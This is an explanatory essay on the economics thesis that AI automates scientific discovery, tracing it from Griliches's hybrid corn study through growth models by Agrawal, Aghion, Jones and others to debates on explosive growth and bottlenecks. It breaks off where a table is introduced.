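# AI as a new method of invention: the economic thesis that AI automates discovery

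## 1957 to 2019: from hybrid corn to deep learning

In the economics of innovation, an invention of a method of invention is a discovery that gives researchers a new way to make many further discoveries. The microscope is an example, but even a very valuable new drug is not. The thesis that artificial intelligence (AI) is also such an invention comes from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019), a book chapter that first circulated as a working paper in 2018. The thesis concerns deep learning, a branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks on large data sets to predict or generate outputs. If the thesis is right, AI will affect the economy mostly by speeding up research in many fields, and much less through its effect on existing jobs. Other economists have since built growth models on the idea and argued over how fast an economy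 with automated research could grow. Some studies have also measured what happens when researchers use AI.

### Hybrid corn

The phrase "method of invention" comes from *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago. Griliches tried to explain why farmers in the American Midwest switched to hybrid corn within a few years in the 1930s, while farmers in the South lagged well behind.

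To make a hybrid, a breeder first fertilises corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years, discarding the poor offspring. The resulting inbred lines are feeble, but crossing two unrelated lines restores vigour, and some crosses outperform the original varieties by a good margin. The botanist G. H. Shull suggested this method in 1908. It was not commercially practical, because the crossed seed had to grow on one of the feeble parents, so yields were low, the seed was expensive, and the kernels did not suit ordinary planting machines. In 1918 Donald F. Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed a solution, the "double cross", in which the breeder makes two ordinary crosses from inbred lines and then crosses those with each other. The seed that the farmer buys then grows on a vigorous plant.

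Jones had not bred a new corn for the nation. He had a procedure, and breeders had to repeat it for every region, because each needed a hybrid that suited its own conditions. Hence the remark by Griliches that hybrid corn was "an invention of a method of inventing". (The 2019 chapter quotes it as "the invention of a method of inventing".)

The dissertation is mostly about how hybrid corn then spread. In Iowa the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed went from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Griliches fitted S-shaped curves to the figures for 31 states and 132 smaller districts, summarising each place by a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. The starting dates depended largely on profit, because seed producers went first to places where a dense market made a local hybrid worth developing and selling. Public money also helped, through a joint breeding programme that the US Department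 of Agriculture and the Corn Belt's experiment stations ran from 1925. Even so, fifteen years passed between Jones's proposal and the first commercial quantities of hybrids from the Iowa and Indiana stations. Even with a method of invention, somebody has to do the inventing place by place and pay for it. Evenson and Kislev (2005) applied the same reasoning to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in poorer countries from the 1960s, and modelled the breeding of new varieties as a search.

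Some critics reject the corn story altogether. Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn* calls economists' claims about hybrid corn myths, because research money flowed into hybrids and breeders in effect abandoned every other line of work. That is a fair worry about cause and effect. If work on the alternatives stopped, nobody knows how much yields would have risen without hybrids, and the rise in yields overstates what hybrids added.

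### Where a better method enters the growth formula

To see why economists care about methods of invention at all, it helps to have the formula that many growth models use for research, the knowledge production function:

**New ideas per year = A^φ × L^λ**

Here A is the stock of existing ideas and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much output rises when researchers are added, allowing for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of new ideas if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. It can be negative if earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

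Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, L^λ / A^(1−φ). For that rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Setting the two equal, for any φ below 1:

**Steady growth of ideas = λn / (1−φ)**

So growth depends on a constantly growing research workforce, and if that workforce stops growing (n = 0), economic growth eventually stops too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) shows that across various industries, products and firms, research effort has risen substantially while output per researcher has dropped sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

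A better method of invention could keep growth up without hiring researchers at that pace. How much it would help depends on which part of the formula it changes. If λ and φ are both 0.5 and the research workforce grows at 2 per cent a year, steady growth is 2 per cent. A new tool that doubled every researcher's output once would raise growth to 4 per cent, but growth would then fall to about 2.9 per cent after fifty years and eventually return to 2. The economy would end up with four times the ideas it would otherwise have had. If the tool instead raised φ to 0.75, steady growth would rise to 4 per cent and stay there.

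Economists do not always distinguish the two cases. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, describe methods of invention as innovations that produce a sustained rise in productivity growth by making research cheaper, and find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is one. In the formula above, a single fall in the cost of research raises productivity growth for decades but not permanently. A permanent rise requires a change in φ or λ, or a tool that keeps improving. Cockburn and colleagues write of reshaping the "ideas production function" without committing to any of these.

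### Why deep learning, and not robots

The chapter's main distinction is between general purpose technologies and methods of invention, which people tend to confuse. A general purpose technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation in the sectors that use it. The electric motor is the textbook example. It changed factories, farms, shops and house-building, but installing one does not give a factory owner a new way of doing research. A technology can be either a general purpose technology or a method of invention without being the other. Cockburn and colleagues illustrate the distinction with four examples.

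| | Narrow use | General purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed-program research software, such as the algorithms that process fMRI brain scans | Deep learning |

An industrial robot repeats a programmed task in a controlled setting. Autonomous vehicles might spread through much of the economy, but they move people and goods rather than generate hypotheses. The fMRI software changed how scientists study the brain, but it is of no use in unrelated fields such as aircraft design. The chapter makes the same point about the OncoMouse, a mouse that geneticists engineered for research, which transformed biomedical work but did not spread to other fields.

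Deep learning goes in the last box because research in many fields depends on classification and prediction, and a neural network can learn to do either from data in cases where older statistical methods perform poorly. The paper opens with Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules might make drugs. The paper describes deep learning only as having the *potential* to sit in that box, so in 2018 the placement was a forecast.

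The paper compares AI to the lens. In the seventeenth century, lenses were valuable directly, in spectacles, but they also went into microscopes and telescopes, which let people see things nobody had seen before and opened whole fields of inquiry. The paper argues that only a handful of inventions have been both general-purpose and methods of invention, and that most of the benefit of each came from the discoveries it made possible.

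One claim is that deep learning will automate discovery, so that researchers can do their existing work more cheaply. For example, a chemist can screen a million molecules by computer and test only the promising ones. Another claim is that deep learning will let researchers tackle problems they couldn't before, as the microscope did. Cheaper screening looks rather like the one-off doubling in the example above. A steady supply of newly tractable problems would do more, since it could replace the easy ideas that earlier researchers have used up. The lens example supports the second claim, while Atomwise mostly illustrates the first.

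### Who would hold the data

The paper also predicts problems, some of them common to all research tools. Toolmakers capture little of the value that later inventors create with their tools, so too few people make them. Giving toolmakers strong property rights can backfire, because they can then hold up the inventors who depend on their tools.

With deep learning, they worried most about access to data, and they recommended policies that encourage data sharing and openness. The basic algorithms were public, but a network's performance is limited by its training data, which companies can keep to themselves. A firm that moved early in a field could build a lead that rivals couldn't close, even without patents. Expecting this, firms would race to collect the same kind of data, and each field's data would end up split among private owners, leaving less for any one researcher to learn from.

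They also feared that if laboratories replaced skilled technical staff with AI, fewer people would spend years training as specialists, because they could no longer count on a career afterward. The deep expertise behind unusual breakthroughs might then become rarer. Prediction also differs from understanding. In the chapter's example, a deep learning system with enough X-ray data might find DNA's double helix quickly and cheaply, but it would probably still take a person who knew the wider biology to notice that the structure suggests how heredity works.

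The economist Matthew Mitchell raised a more basic doubt in *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"* (2019), a reply printed alongside the chapter. He wrote that it is not obvious whether AI is a technology for innovation or a very efficient way to imitate. Machine learning is a sophisticated kind of mimicry that picks up what has worked and exploits it. A news aggregator, for example, uses machine learning to match readers with stories. It is a new and useful service, but it relies on other people's journalism, and some publishers have called it copyright infringement. Mitchell concludes that it is both innovation and imitation, like many inventions that build on earlier ones.

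The distinction matters because the two possibilities often call for opposite policies. Inventors need less patent protection to recover their costs if AI makes inventing cheaper, but more if it makes copying cheaper. Mitchell also sharpened the worry about data by comparing AI to a hammer that both needs nails and produces them. Google's search engine attracted users because it was better, the users generated data, and the data entrenched Google's position. Forcing such a firm to share its data helps others invent, but it also weakens the incentive to invest in AI in the first place.

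### Counting papers

The chapter includes a rough test of whether deep learning was becoming a general tool. If it was, Cockburn and colleagues reasoned, learning papers should be moving out of computer science and into other fields. They searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for AI keywords and sorted 95,840 papers from 1990 to 2015 by type. About 61 per cent fell under learning, 22 per cent under robotics and 12 per cent under symbolic systems, the older style of AI in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. They did the same with 13,615 US patents.

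The number of learning papers outside computer science more than doubled in the seven years from 2009, and by 2015 they made up just under half of all AI papers. Meanwhile, the number of AI papers in computer science journals stagnated. The counts by field, with robotics for comparison, are as follows.

| Field | Learning, 2004–06 | Learning, 2013–15 | Growth | Robotics, 2004–06 | Robotics, 2013–15 | Growth |
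|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 133% | 33 | 65 | 97% |
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | 258% | 31 | 139 | 348% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 123% | 69 | 83 | 20% |
| Materials science | 209 | 429 | 105% | 36 | 225 | 525% |
| Chemistry | 325 | 490 | 51% | 24 | 92 | 283% |
| Physics | 343 | 388 | 13% | 52 | 122 | 135% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% | 45 | 80 | 78% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% | 1,431 | 1,322 | −8% |

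The spread of papers across fields is evidence of a general purpose technology, but it doesn't show whether a biologist discovers more per year with a neural network than without one, as a method of invention should allow. The paper accordingly reported support for "at least one of our hypotheses", the one about general purpose technology. The patents supported that hypothesis less strongly, because robotics still led learning among them and 77 per cent of all the AI patents were in computing.

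The robotics columns also fit the paper's account poorly. On that account, robotics should have stayed closer to production, yet robotics papers grew faster than learning papers in materials science, chemistry, physics, mathematics and neuroscience. Across the ten fields listed besides computer science and telecommunications, robotics papers rose by 144 per cent and learning papers by 79 per cent. Growth rates alone therefore make robotics look like the faster-spreading technology, but its figures start from very small bases, and learning added about four times as many papers (2,076 against 508).

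The keyword list may be part of the explanation. It puts computer vision under robotics, even though the authors' own example of deep learning's breakthrough is an image-recognition contest. It also puts natural language processing under symbolic systems, so some deep learning papers were counted in the wrong categories. Conversely, it wrongly counts "decision-making" and "Logic Theorist", the name of a famous symbolic program from the 1950s, as learning terms.

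Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence in science* that neuroscience poses its own problem, because a neuroscientist who writes "neural network" may mean a biological one. Neuroscience supplied a third of the growth in learning papers across those ten fields. Excluding it lowers the rise from 79 to 59 per cent, so the spread is still clear. Later and much larger counts confirm it. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, found that among roughly 80 million papers in 20 fields, the number engaging with AI grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022.

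### A closer look at the health sciences

Bianchini and colleagues also tried to find out how neural networks affected the research that used them. Their sample was 356,037 papers published in health science journals between 2001 and 2015. They compared the 4,560 that used neural networks with the rest on novelty and citations. Their measure of novelty treats new knowledge as a new combination of old knowledge. A paper scores if its reference list pairs two journals that no earlier paper in the sample had cited together, and if another paper cites the pair within three years. Pairs from distant fields score higher. The comparison controls for the number of authors and references, the journal's standing, the field and the year.

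Bianchini and colleagues found that papers using neural networks were 18.6 per cent less novel within the health sciences, but there was no significant difference when they counted references to all fields. The neural network papers also drew about 10 per cent more citations on average, with more variation from paper to paper. Bianchini and colleagues conclude that health researchers were using the technique to study their field's existing questions in more depth, not to connect distant areas of knowledge. This is mild evidence for the chapter's claim that AI automates discovery and against its claim that AI widens the set of problems.

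This evidence is only mild, though. In a comparison of papers from the same journal, field and year, the novelty shortfall in the health sciences almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant. Across all fields, the neural network papers were slightly more novel. The shortfall returned under a different matching method. Researchers also choose whether to use neural networks, so any difference may partly reflect which people and projects adopt them. And reference lists are a rough measure of originality, because a paper could report a new treatment while citing the same journals as other papers.

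The paper calls AI an "emerging general method of invention", dropping "general-purpose" from the original label. One reason was that neural network papers, despite their growth, made up only about 1 per cent of publications in the physical sciences and 0.3 per cent in the life sciences in 2018.

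## 2018 to 2026: models of AI as a guide to combining ideas

The knowledge production function includes existing ideas as an input to new ones, but doesn't explain how researchers get from one to the other. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that new ideas come from combining old ones, a process he called recombinant growth. He compared it to plant breeding, in which each new variety can be used in later crosses. One of his examples was Thomas Edison, who arrived at domestic electric lighting by combining his "electric candle" (the light bulb) with the existing idea of a gas distribution network. The number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous, so the hard part is finding the few good ones.

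Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) model AI as a guide to combining ideas. Their chapter, *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, first circulated in 2018 and expresses the argument of Cockburn and colleagues mathematically.

### From ideas to combinations

Suppose the world has A ideas and a single researcher can reach only A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher reaches 10 ideas when there are 100, and 100 when there are 10,000, so the share within reach falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The share that one person can master shrinks as knowledge grows, which economists call the burden of knowledge.

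Each idea within reach is either in a given combination or out of it. The number of possible combinations is therefore:

**Z = 2^(A^φ)**

Every extra idea within reach doubles Z. Ten ideas allow 1,024 combinations, and a hundred allow about 10^30. Most of these are useless, and researchers have already found some of the good ones. The model turns combinations into discoveries with a second formula (leaving out a constant multiplier):

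**Discoveries per researcher = (Z^θ − 1) / θ, or ln Z when θ = 0**

Here θ (theta) measures how well researchers can find useful combinations. When Z is large, a 1 per cent increase in combinations yields about θ per cent more discoveries. At θ = 1, discoveries grow in step with combinations. At θ = 0, doubling the number of combinations adds only 0.69 of a discovery, however many combinations there were before. Agrawal and colleagues interpret θ = 0 as local search, in which an inventor starts from something that works and changes one element at a time.

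Multiplying by L^λ, the number of researchers adjusted for duplicated work, gives the total for the economy. At θ = 0, ln Z is 0.69 × A^φ, and the result is the familiar knowledge production function with a constant in front. The ordinary formula is therefore a special case of the search model, where researchers are poor at searching.

The following table gives discoveries per researcher when A = 100.

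| | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **φ = 0.5** (10 ideas within reach, 1,024 combinations) | 6.9 | 10 | 15 |
| **φ = 0.6** (about 16 ideas, 59,000 combinations) | 11 | 20 | 40 |

Better access to knowledge and better prediction reinforce each other. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 4 discoveries when θ is 0, but 25 when θ is 0.2.

The chapter also models research teams. With φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, two researchers whose knowledge does not overlap make 30 discoveries if they pool the ideas they can reach, compared with 20 if they work apart. Pooling has no benefit at θ = 0. Overlapping knowledge and duplication between teams both reduce the benefit.

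### A permanent gain and a temporary one

In this model, AI can help in two main ways. Search tools raise φ by helping researchers find existing knowledge. BenchSci, for example, searches published papers for suitable antibodies and other compounds for an experiment. Prediction tools raise θ. Deep Genomics, for example, predicts what happens in a cell when its DNA changes.

The steady growth rate is λn / (1 − φ), so if λ is 1 and the research workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 permanently lifts growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. By contrast, raising θ speeds up growth only temporarily, as a one-off rise in researchers' output does.

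In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, a better way of finding papers raises growth permanently, but a better way of finding drugs does not. This odd difference comes from their assumption that φ stays constant as knowledge grows while θ shrinks towards zero, on the grounds that the space of combinations eventually becomes too complex for any discovery tool. They acknowledge that the assumption is convenient, since without it growth can rise without bound, which they say would break any reasonable growth model.

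A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assumption. The table gives discoveries divided by A, a ratio proportional to the growth rate of ideas, with φ = 0.5 and a research workforce that never grows.

| Existing ideas (A) | θ = 0 | θ fixed at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 1.02 |
| 40,000 | 0.003 | 262 |

With θ fixed at 0.1, growth slows at first, just as it does when ideas are getting harder to find, and then rises without limit. Any positive θ, however small, eventually has this effect. The long-run forecast therefore depends on whether θ falls to zero or settles slightly above it, and the chapter gives no estimate of θ.

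θ may not have to fall. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) point out in *Superhuman Science* that people build prediction models from data on past successes and failures. A growing stock of knowledge therefore improves the models, while also increasing the number of possible combinations to search. The 2019 model includes only the second effect.

### Ranking candidates for costly tests

The later models are narrower and closer to what laboratories do. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, suggested that a general model of combining ideas might suit an AI with something like human general intelligence. The tools scientists were using, however, searched a fixed space of designs, such as possible molecules. The paper, published in a journal in 2024, models the value of such a tool when every test costs money.

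A predictive model estimates each candidate's probability of success, and the firm ranks the candidates from most to least likely to succeed. It tests them in that order until one succeeds or the expected value of the next test falls below its cost. The ranking gives a hazard function, which is the chance that each test succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. Statisticians use the same mathematics to model how long patients survive or machines keep running. Here it gives the chance of a discovery, the expected length of the search and the expected profit.

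Suppose a successful drug is worth $10 million and a test costs $1 million. A weak model gives its five best candidates chances of success of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 8 per cent. The firm will test at most four, because the fifth test would return only $0.8 million on average. A stronger model gives its five best candidates chances of 80, 60, 40, 20 and 12 per cent, and all the others less than 10 per cent. If the test results are independent, the outcomes are as follows.

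| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of tests | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of finding a drug | 64% | 97% |
| Average number of tests | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Expected profit | $3.8 million | $8.3 million |

Agrawal and colleagues sum up this kind of result as "better, faster, cheaper" innovation. "Faster" is the least certain of the three, because a stronger model makes an early success more likely but also makes more candidates worth testing, which in some cases could lengthen the average search.

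They then let the firm choose how to test. Testing candidates one at a time saves money, because the firm can stop when it finds a success. But if each test takes a year, testing in sequence causes long delays, and it may be better to run many tests at once and pay for all of them. This gives two regimes, one with slow tests in parallel and one with fast tests in sequence. The paper argues that moving science from the first to the second could bring large benefits, and presents "self-driving labs", where a robot tests what an AI proposes and the AI learns from the result, as a way to do it. Without investment in testing capacity, much of the gain from better prediction may never materialize.

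*Superhuman Science*, by Agrawal and colleagues, shows that better prediction can either increase or reduce the number of tests worth running. The same numbers illustrate this if the firm must order all its tests in advance. If it needs only one drug, three tests are worth running with the weak model but only two with the strong one, because those two are very likely to produce at least one success. If every successful drug has its own market, switching to the strong model raises the number from four to five.

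Real drug development also has several screening stages between the first prediction and the final trial, and each screen produces errors. Suppose a candidate starts with a 10 per cent chance of success, and each screen wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good candidates and wrongly passes 20 per cent of bad ones. After passing one screen the candidate has a 31 per cent chance, and after two it has 64 per cent. If the screens were no better than coin tosses, the chance would still be 10 per cent. Poor screens and expensive trials reduce the number of candidates worth putting into the pipeline, which lowers the return on a better prediction model at the start. AI may also improve the screens. One obstacle is that researchers have little incentive to publish failed experiments, which make useful training data.

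### Four stages of research

These models explain what AI is worth to a firm that already knows what it is looking for. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, went back to growth and included the earlier steps. They define research productivity as the growth rate of ideas per scientist, and write it as a product:

**Research productivity = α × β × γ × δ**

In this formula, α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, and β measures how readily it turns the question into an idea. γ is the chance that a proposed design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run per period. In drug discovery, the question might be how to treat a disease in which a certain protein malfunctions. The idea is a family of small molecules that might bind to the protein, the design is a specific molecule, and the test shows whether it binds.

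So far AI has helped most with designs. The chapter explains this with an argument from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a problem suits AI if it has too many possibilities to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to learn from. Predicting the shapes of proteins, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, meets all three conditions.

AI can also help with questions. In one of the chapter's examples, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan started from the fact that a defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. Nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people who compared them with the originals noticed that the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller. The effect of grooming is easy to guess, but a person looking through thousands of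 ordinary mug shots would probably have missed the effect of a fuller face.

Prediction tools can raise growth much more in the 2026 formula than in the 2019 model. If AI doubles γ and nothing else changes, the growth rate of ideas doubles permanently. This is because the new chapter makes new ideas proportional to the whole stock of existing ones. In the earlier notation, φ is now 1, and the model no longer includes the burden of knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues say that they chose strong assumptions to get this simple form. They also adopt the measure of research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found to be falling, so AI would have to offset that decline before growth could rise.

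Because the formula multiplies the stages, it also fails to capture bottlenecks, the slow tasks that limit a whole process however fast the others become. The chapter warns repeatedly that slow experiments and clinical trials may hold back the gains from AI, and this may well be right. But in the formula, making γ ten times larger makes research ten times more productive even if testing is as slow as before.

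Agrawal and colleagues call AI a "general purpose meta-technology", their name for a general purpose technology that is also a method of invention. They give the printing press as another example. They expect AI's benefits, like those of earlier general purpose technologies, to depend on further investment, including in people. A related model of theirs divides scientists into those who know how to use AI and those who don't. In that model, better AI raises productivity more when the first group is larger, and a shortage of these experts raises their pay relative to everyone else's.

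They write that explosive growth is "trivial" to produce in models of this kind, and the calculation with θ fixed at 0.1 confirms this. They choose to consider only changes in a steady growth rate, and would regard a rise from 2 to 4 per cent a year as transformational. This restriction keeps the model manageable and is reasonable given how rarely long-run growth has changed even slightly. But because they exclude explosive growth from the start, the model can't be evidence that it won't happen.

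### The assumption about judgment

The chapter treats AI as a tool for human scientists because it assumes that judgment will remain hard for AI over the next "say 10 years". Judgment here means the ability to see what matters in a situation, real or imagined. A scientist uses it to decide which anomaly is worth pursuing, to guess at a cause, or to choose between a drug that works better and one that is safer. The chapter doesn't rule out that AI will eventually acquire judgment.

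The main illustration Agrawal and colleagues use is ARC, a series of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from two or three examples. When the second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025, AI systems at first scored in the low single digits. By the chapter's final edit in early 2026, the best system scored 54 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow further but persist across the wide range of areas where human judgment excels.

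Puzzles with a correct answer are a narrow test of judgment, and doing well on them doesn't show that an AI can choose a good research question. But the authors called ARC a quintessential example of the reasoning they had in mind, and on ARC-AGI-2 AI closed most of the gap with people in about a year. Given that pace, ten years is a long time for the assumption to hold. If it fails, so does the split between human judgment and machine prediction, and the question becomes what happens when AI can do every stage.

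### Near and distant ideas

None of these growth models accounts for how far apart the combined ideas are. Joining two ideas from the same field is usually safer, while joining ideas from distant fields fails more often but can open up a new line of work. *Superhuman Science* touches on this choice by showing that better prediction can favour long shots. Suppose one molecule has a 50 per cent chance of earning $10 million, another has a 10 per cent chance of earning $18 million, and each test costs $1 million. Weitzman's 1979 rule for ordering the tests divides the cost of a test by the chance of success and subtracts the result from the payoff, so both molecules score $8 million. If a better model raises the chances to 60 and 12 per cent, the scores become $8.3 million and $9.7 million, and the firm should test the second molecule first.

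Competition may have the opposite effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how distant the ideas they combine are. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another innovator displaces it. AI performs some share of the research tasks and, by assumption, helps most with distant combinations. But AI helps rivals too, so each monopoly ends sooner. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a monopoly is worth ten years of profit if the chance of displacement is 5 per cent a year, but only four if that chance rises to 20 per cent.

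Under some conditions, as AI takes over more of the research, firms first combine more distant ideas and then shift back to closer ones. Growth may keep rising during the second phase because smaller innovations arrive more often, but it can slow if the distance falls fast enough. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that when the gain in knowledge from each innovation is below a certain threshold, firms combine ideas that are closer together than is best for society.

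In the model, more automation can lead firms to choose less distant combinations only because a more distant combination creates more openings for later researchers, including the rivals who will displace its inventor. The result is therefore plausible in a young field where one breakthrough attracts many competitors, and less plausible where patents or secrecy keep them out.

In two papers from 2025, the economist Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite sequence by modelling AI as a tool that fills the gaps between things people already know. In his models, weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work on familiar topics, so scientists do more incremental research, and only a sufficiently capable AI leads them towards novel questions. Bazzichi and colleagues instead assume that AI is most useful for connecting distant fields. The sequence to expect depends largely on which description fits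 the tools that researchers have.

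## 2017 to 2026: would automated discovery make growth explode?

In the search models, people do the research and AI makes them better at it. If machines did the research themselves, growth would no longer depend on how many researchers a country can train, because an economy can build more machines.

### When machines do the research

How many machine researchers an economy can run depends on the ideas it already has. Better chip designs and better software make each one cheaper, and a richer economy can pay for more of them. Suppose their effective number grows as A^η, so that 1 per cent more ideas means η (eta) per cent more researchers. Putting this in place of L in the knowledge production function gives:

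**New ideas per year = A^φ × (A^η)^λ = A^(φ + λη)**

Dividing by A gives the growth rate. If φ + λη is below 1, growth slows as ideas accumulate, and if it equals 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, each new idea raises the growth rate, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is impossible, so the formula must stop holding before then, but growth could first become far faster than it has ever been.

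The table gives the stock of ideas when φ is 0.5, λ is 1 and A starts at 1.

| Time | η = 0.4 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

At η = 0.4 the growth rate keeps falling, and by time 10 it is half its starting value. But the three columns are similar at time 1, so it would be hard to tell from early data which path an economy was on.

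Explosive growth may also be far off. In the table, ideas start out growing at 100 per cent per period. If that corresponds to 2 per cent a year, each period lasts 50 years, and the explosion would take 500 years with η at 0.6 or 50 years with η at 1.5.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) was the first full account in economics of how automated research could cause such a singularity and what could prevent it. In its main example, machines do every research task. The machines are capital, which the economy builds out of its output, and output rises with ideas. That makes η roughly 1. If λ is also 1, growth explodes for any φ above zero.

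They distinguish this case from a milder one, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. The milder explosion can happen without automated research. If machines can do every task in ordinary production, including making more machines, continuing technical progress is enough to make growth accelerate.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). Automating production raises growth in almost every model, while automating research alone may or may not. In one of their examples, land and other natural resources earn 5 per cent of income and machines can do everything else. Each 1 per cent of technical progress then produces 20 per cent growth in output, compared with about 1.5 per cent at today's capital share. So some forecasts of very fast growth depend little on the thesis that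 AI automates discovery.

### Tasks that stay slow

Aghion and colleagues also gave reasons why the explosion might never happen. One is that the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than machines' ability to find them, which in their example means φ is zero or less. An AI might escape the burden of knowledge because it can absorb far more than a person can. But if earlier researchers have already caught the easy fish, AI "would not change what is in the pond".

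Their other main reason is bottlenecks. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, while services that improve slowly take up a growing share. Growth then depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide things such as which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

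How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all costs become free and unlimited. Output then rises by the factor:

**(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))**

At σ = 0.5, this works like a job whose steps are done one after another. If a step that takes a third of the time becomes instant, the job takes two-thirds as long, so a worker can finish 1.5 times as many jobs in the same time. A higher σ means that people can partly work around the slow steps.

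In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 per cent of US output, and to all work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third. The table also includes a case in which nearly everything becomes free.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
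| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Nearly everything (s = 95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

Unlimited free thinking would therefore raise output by a fifth or multiply it by five, depending on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and they cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. A σ of one or more seems unlikely, because making even one task free would then make output infinite, and computers have already made arithmetic almost free. Values below one still allow a wide range of gains in output.

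The formula also describes a one-off gain from automating a fixed set of tasks, but growth can stay higher if automation keeps spreading. In the 2017 chapter, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, so the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ and φ both at 0.5 and λ at 1, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year would sustain 4 per cent growth in ideas without additional researchers. This outcome lies between a temporary boost and an explosion, and it doesn't require machines to ever automate every research task.

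### A forecast that leaves science out

Agrawal and colleagues say economists are far from a consensus on AI and growth, and cite Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones as contrasting examples. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) gives the lowest of the well-known forecasts. It estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years.

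For small improvements, the gain to the economy is the share of costs affected times the average saving, whatever the value of σ. According to Acemoglu in Fortune (2024), AI affects about 4.6 per cent of tasks and improves productivity in them by about 14 per cent. He then lowers his estimate of the economy-wide gain to less than 0.53 per cent, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

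Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. The larger problem for the thesis about discovery is that the calculation covers AI's effect on existing work but omits its effect on discovery, which Cockburn and colleagues expected to matter most. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about Acemoglu's paper, objects that the paper rules out gains from better science because they may take more than ten years to arrive. Acemoglu acknowledged in Fortune that AI could revolutionise the process of science. MIT Sloan quotes his paper as naming only two changes that would alter the estimate much: more affected tasks, and AI that is better at making discoveries such as new materials and drugs.

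### Bottlenecks inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the bottleneck argument to research. He considers a laboratory with a fixed budget that spends about a third of it on equipment, buildings and materials. If all the tasks that machines now do became infinitely productive, research would be 2.25 times as fast at σ = 0.5. This is higher than the factor of 1.5 in the table because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that are still slow. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, leaving particle accelerators and centrifuges as they are, the factor would be 1.44.

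Larger gains require AI to take over what people do. The following limits assume σ = 0.5 and infinitely productive machines.

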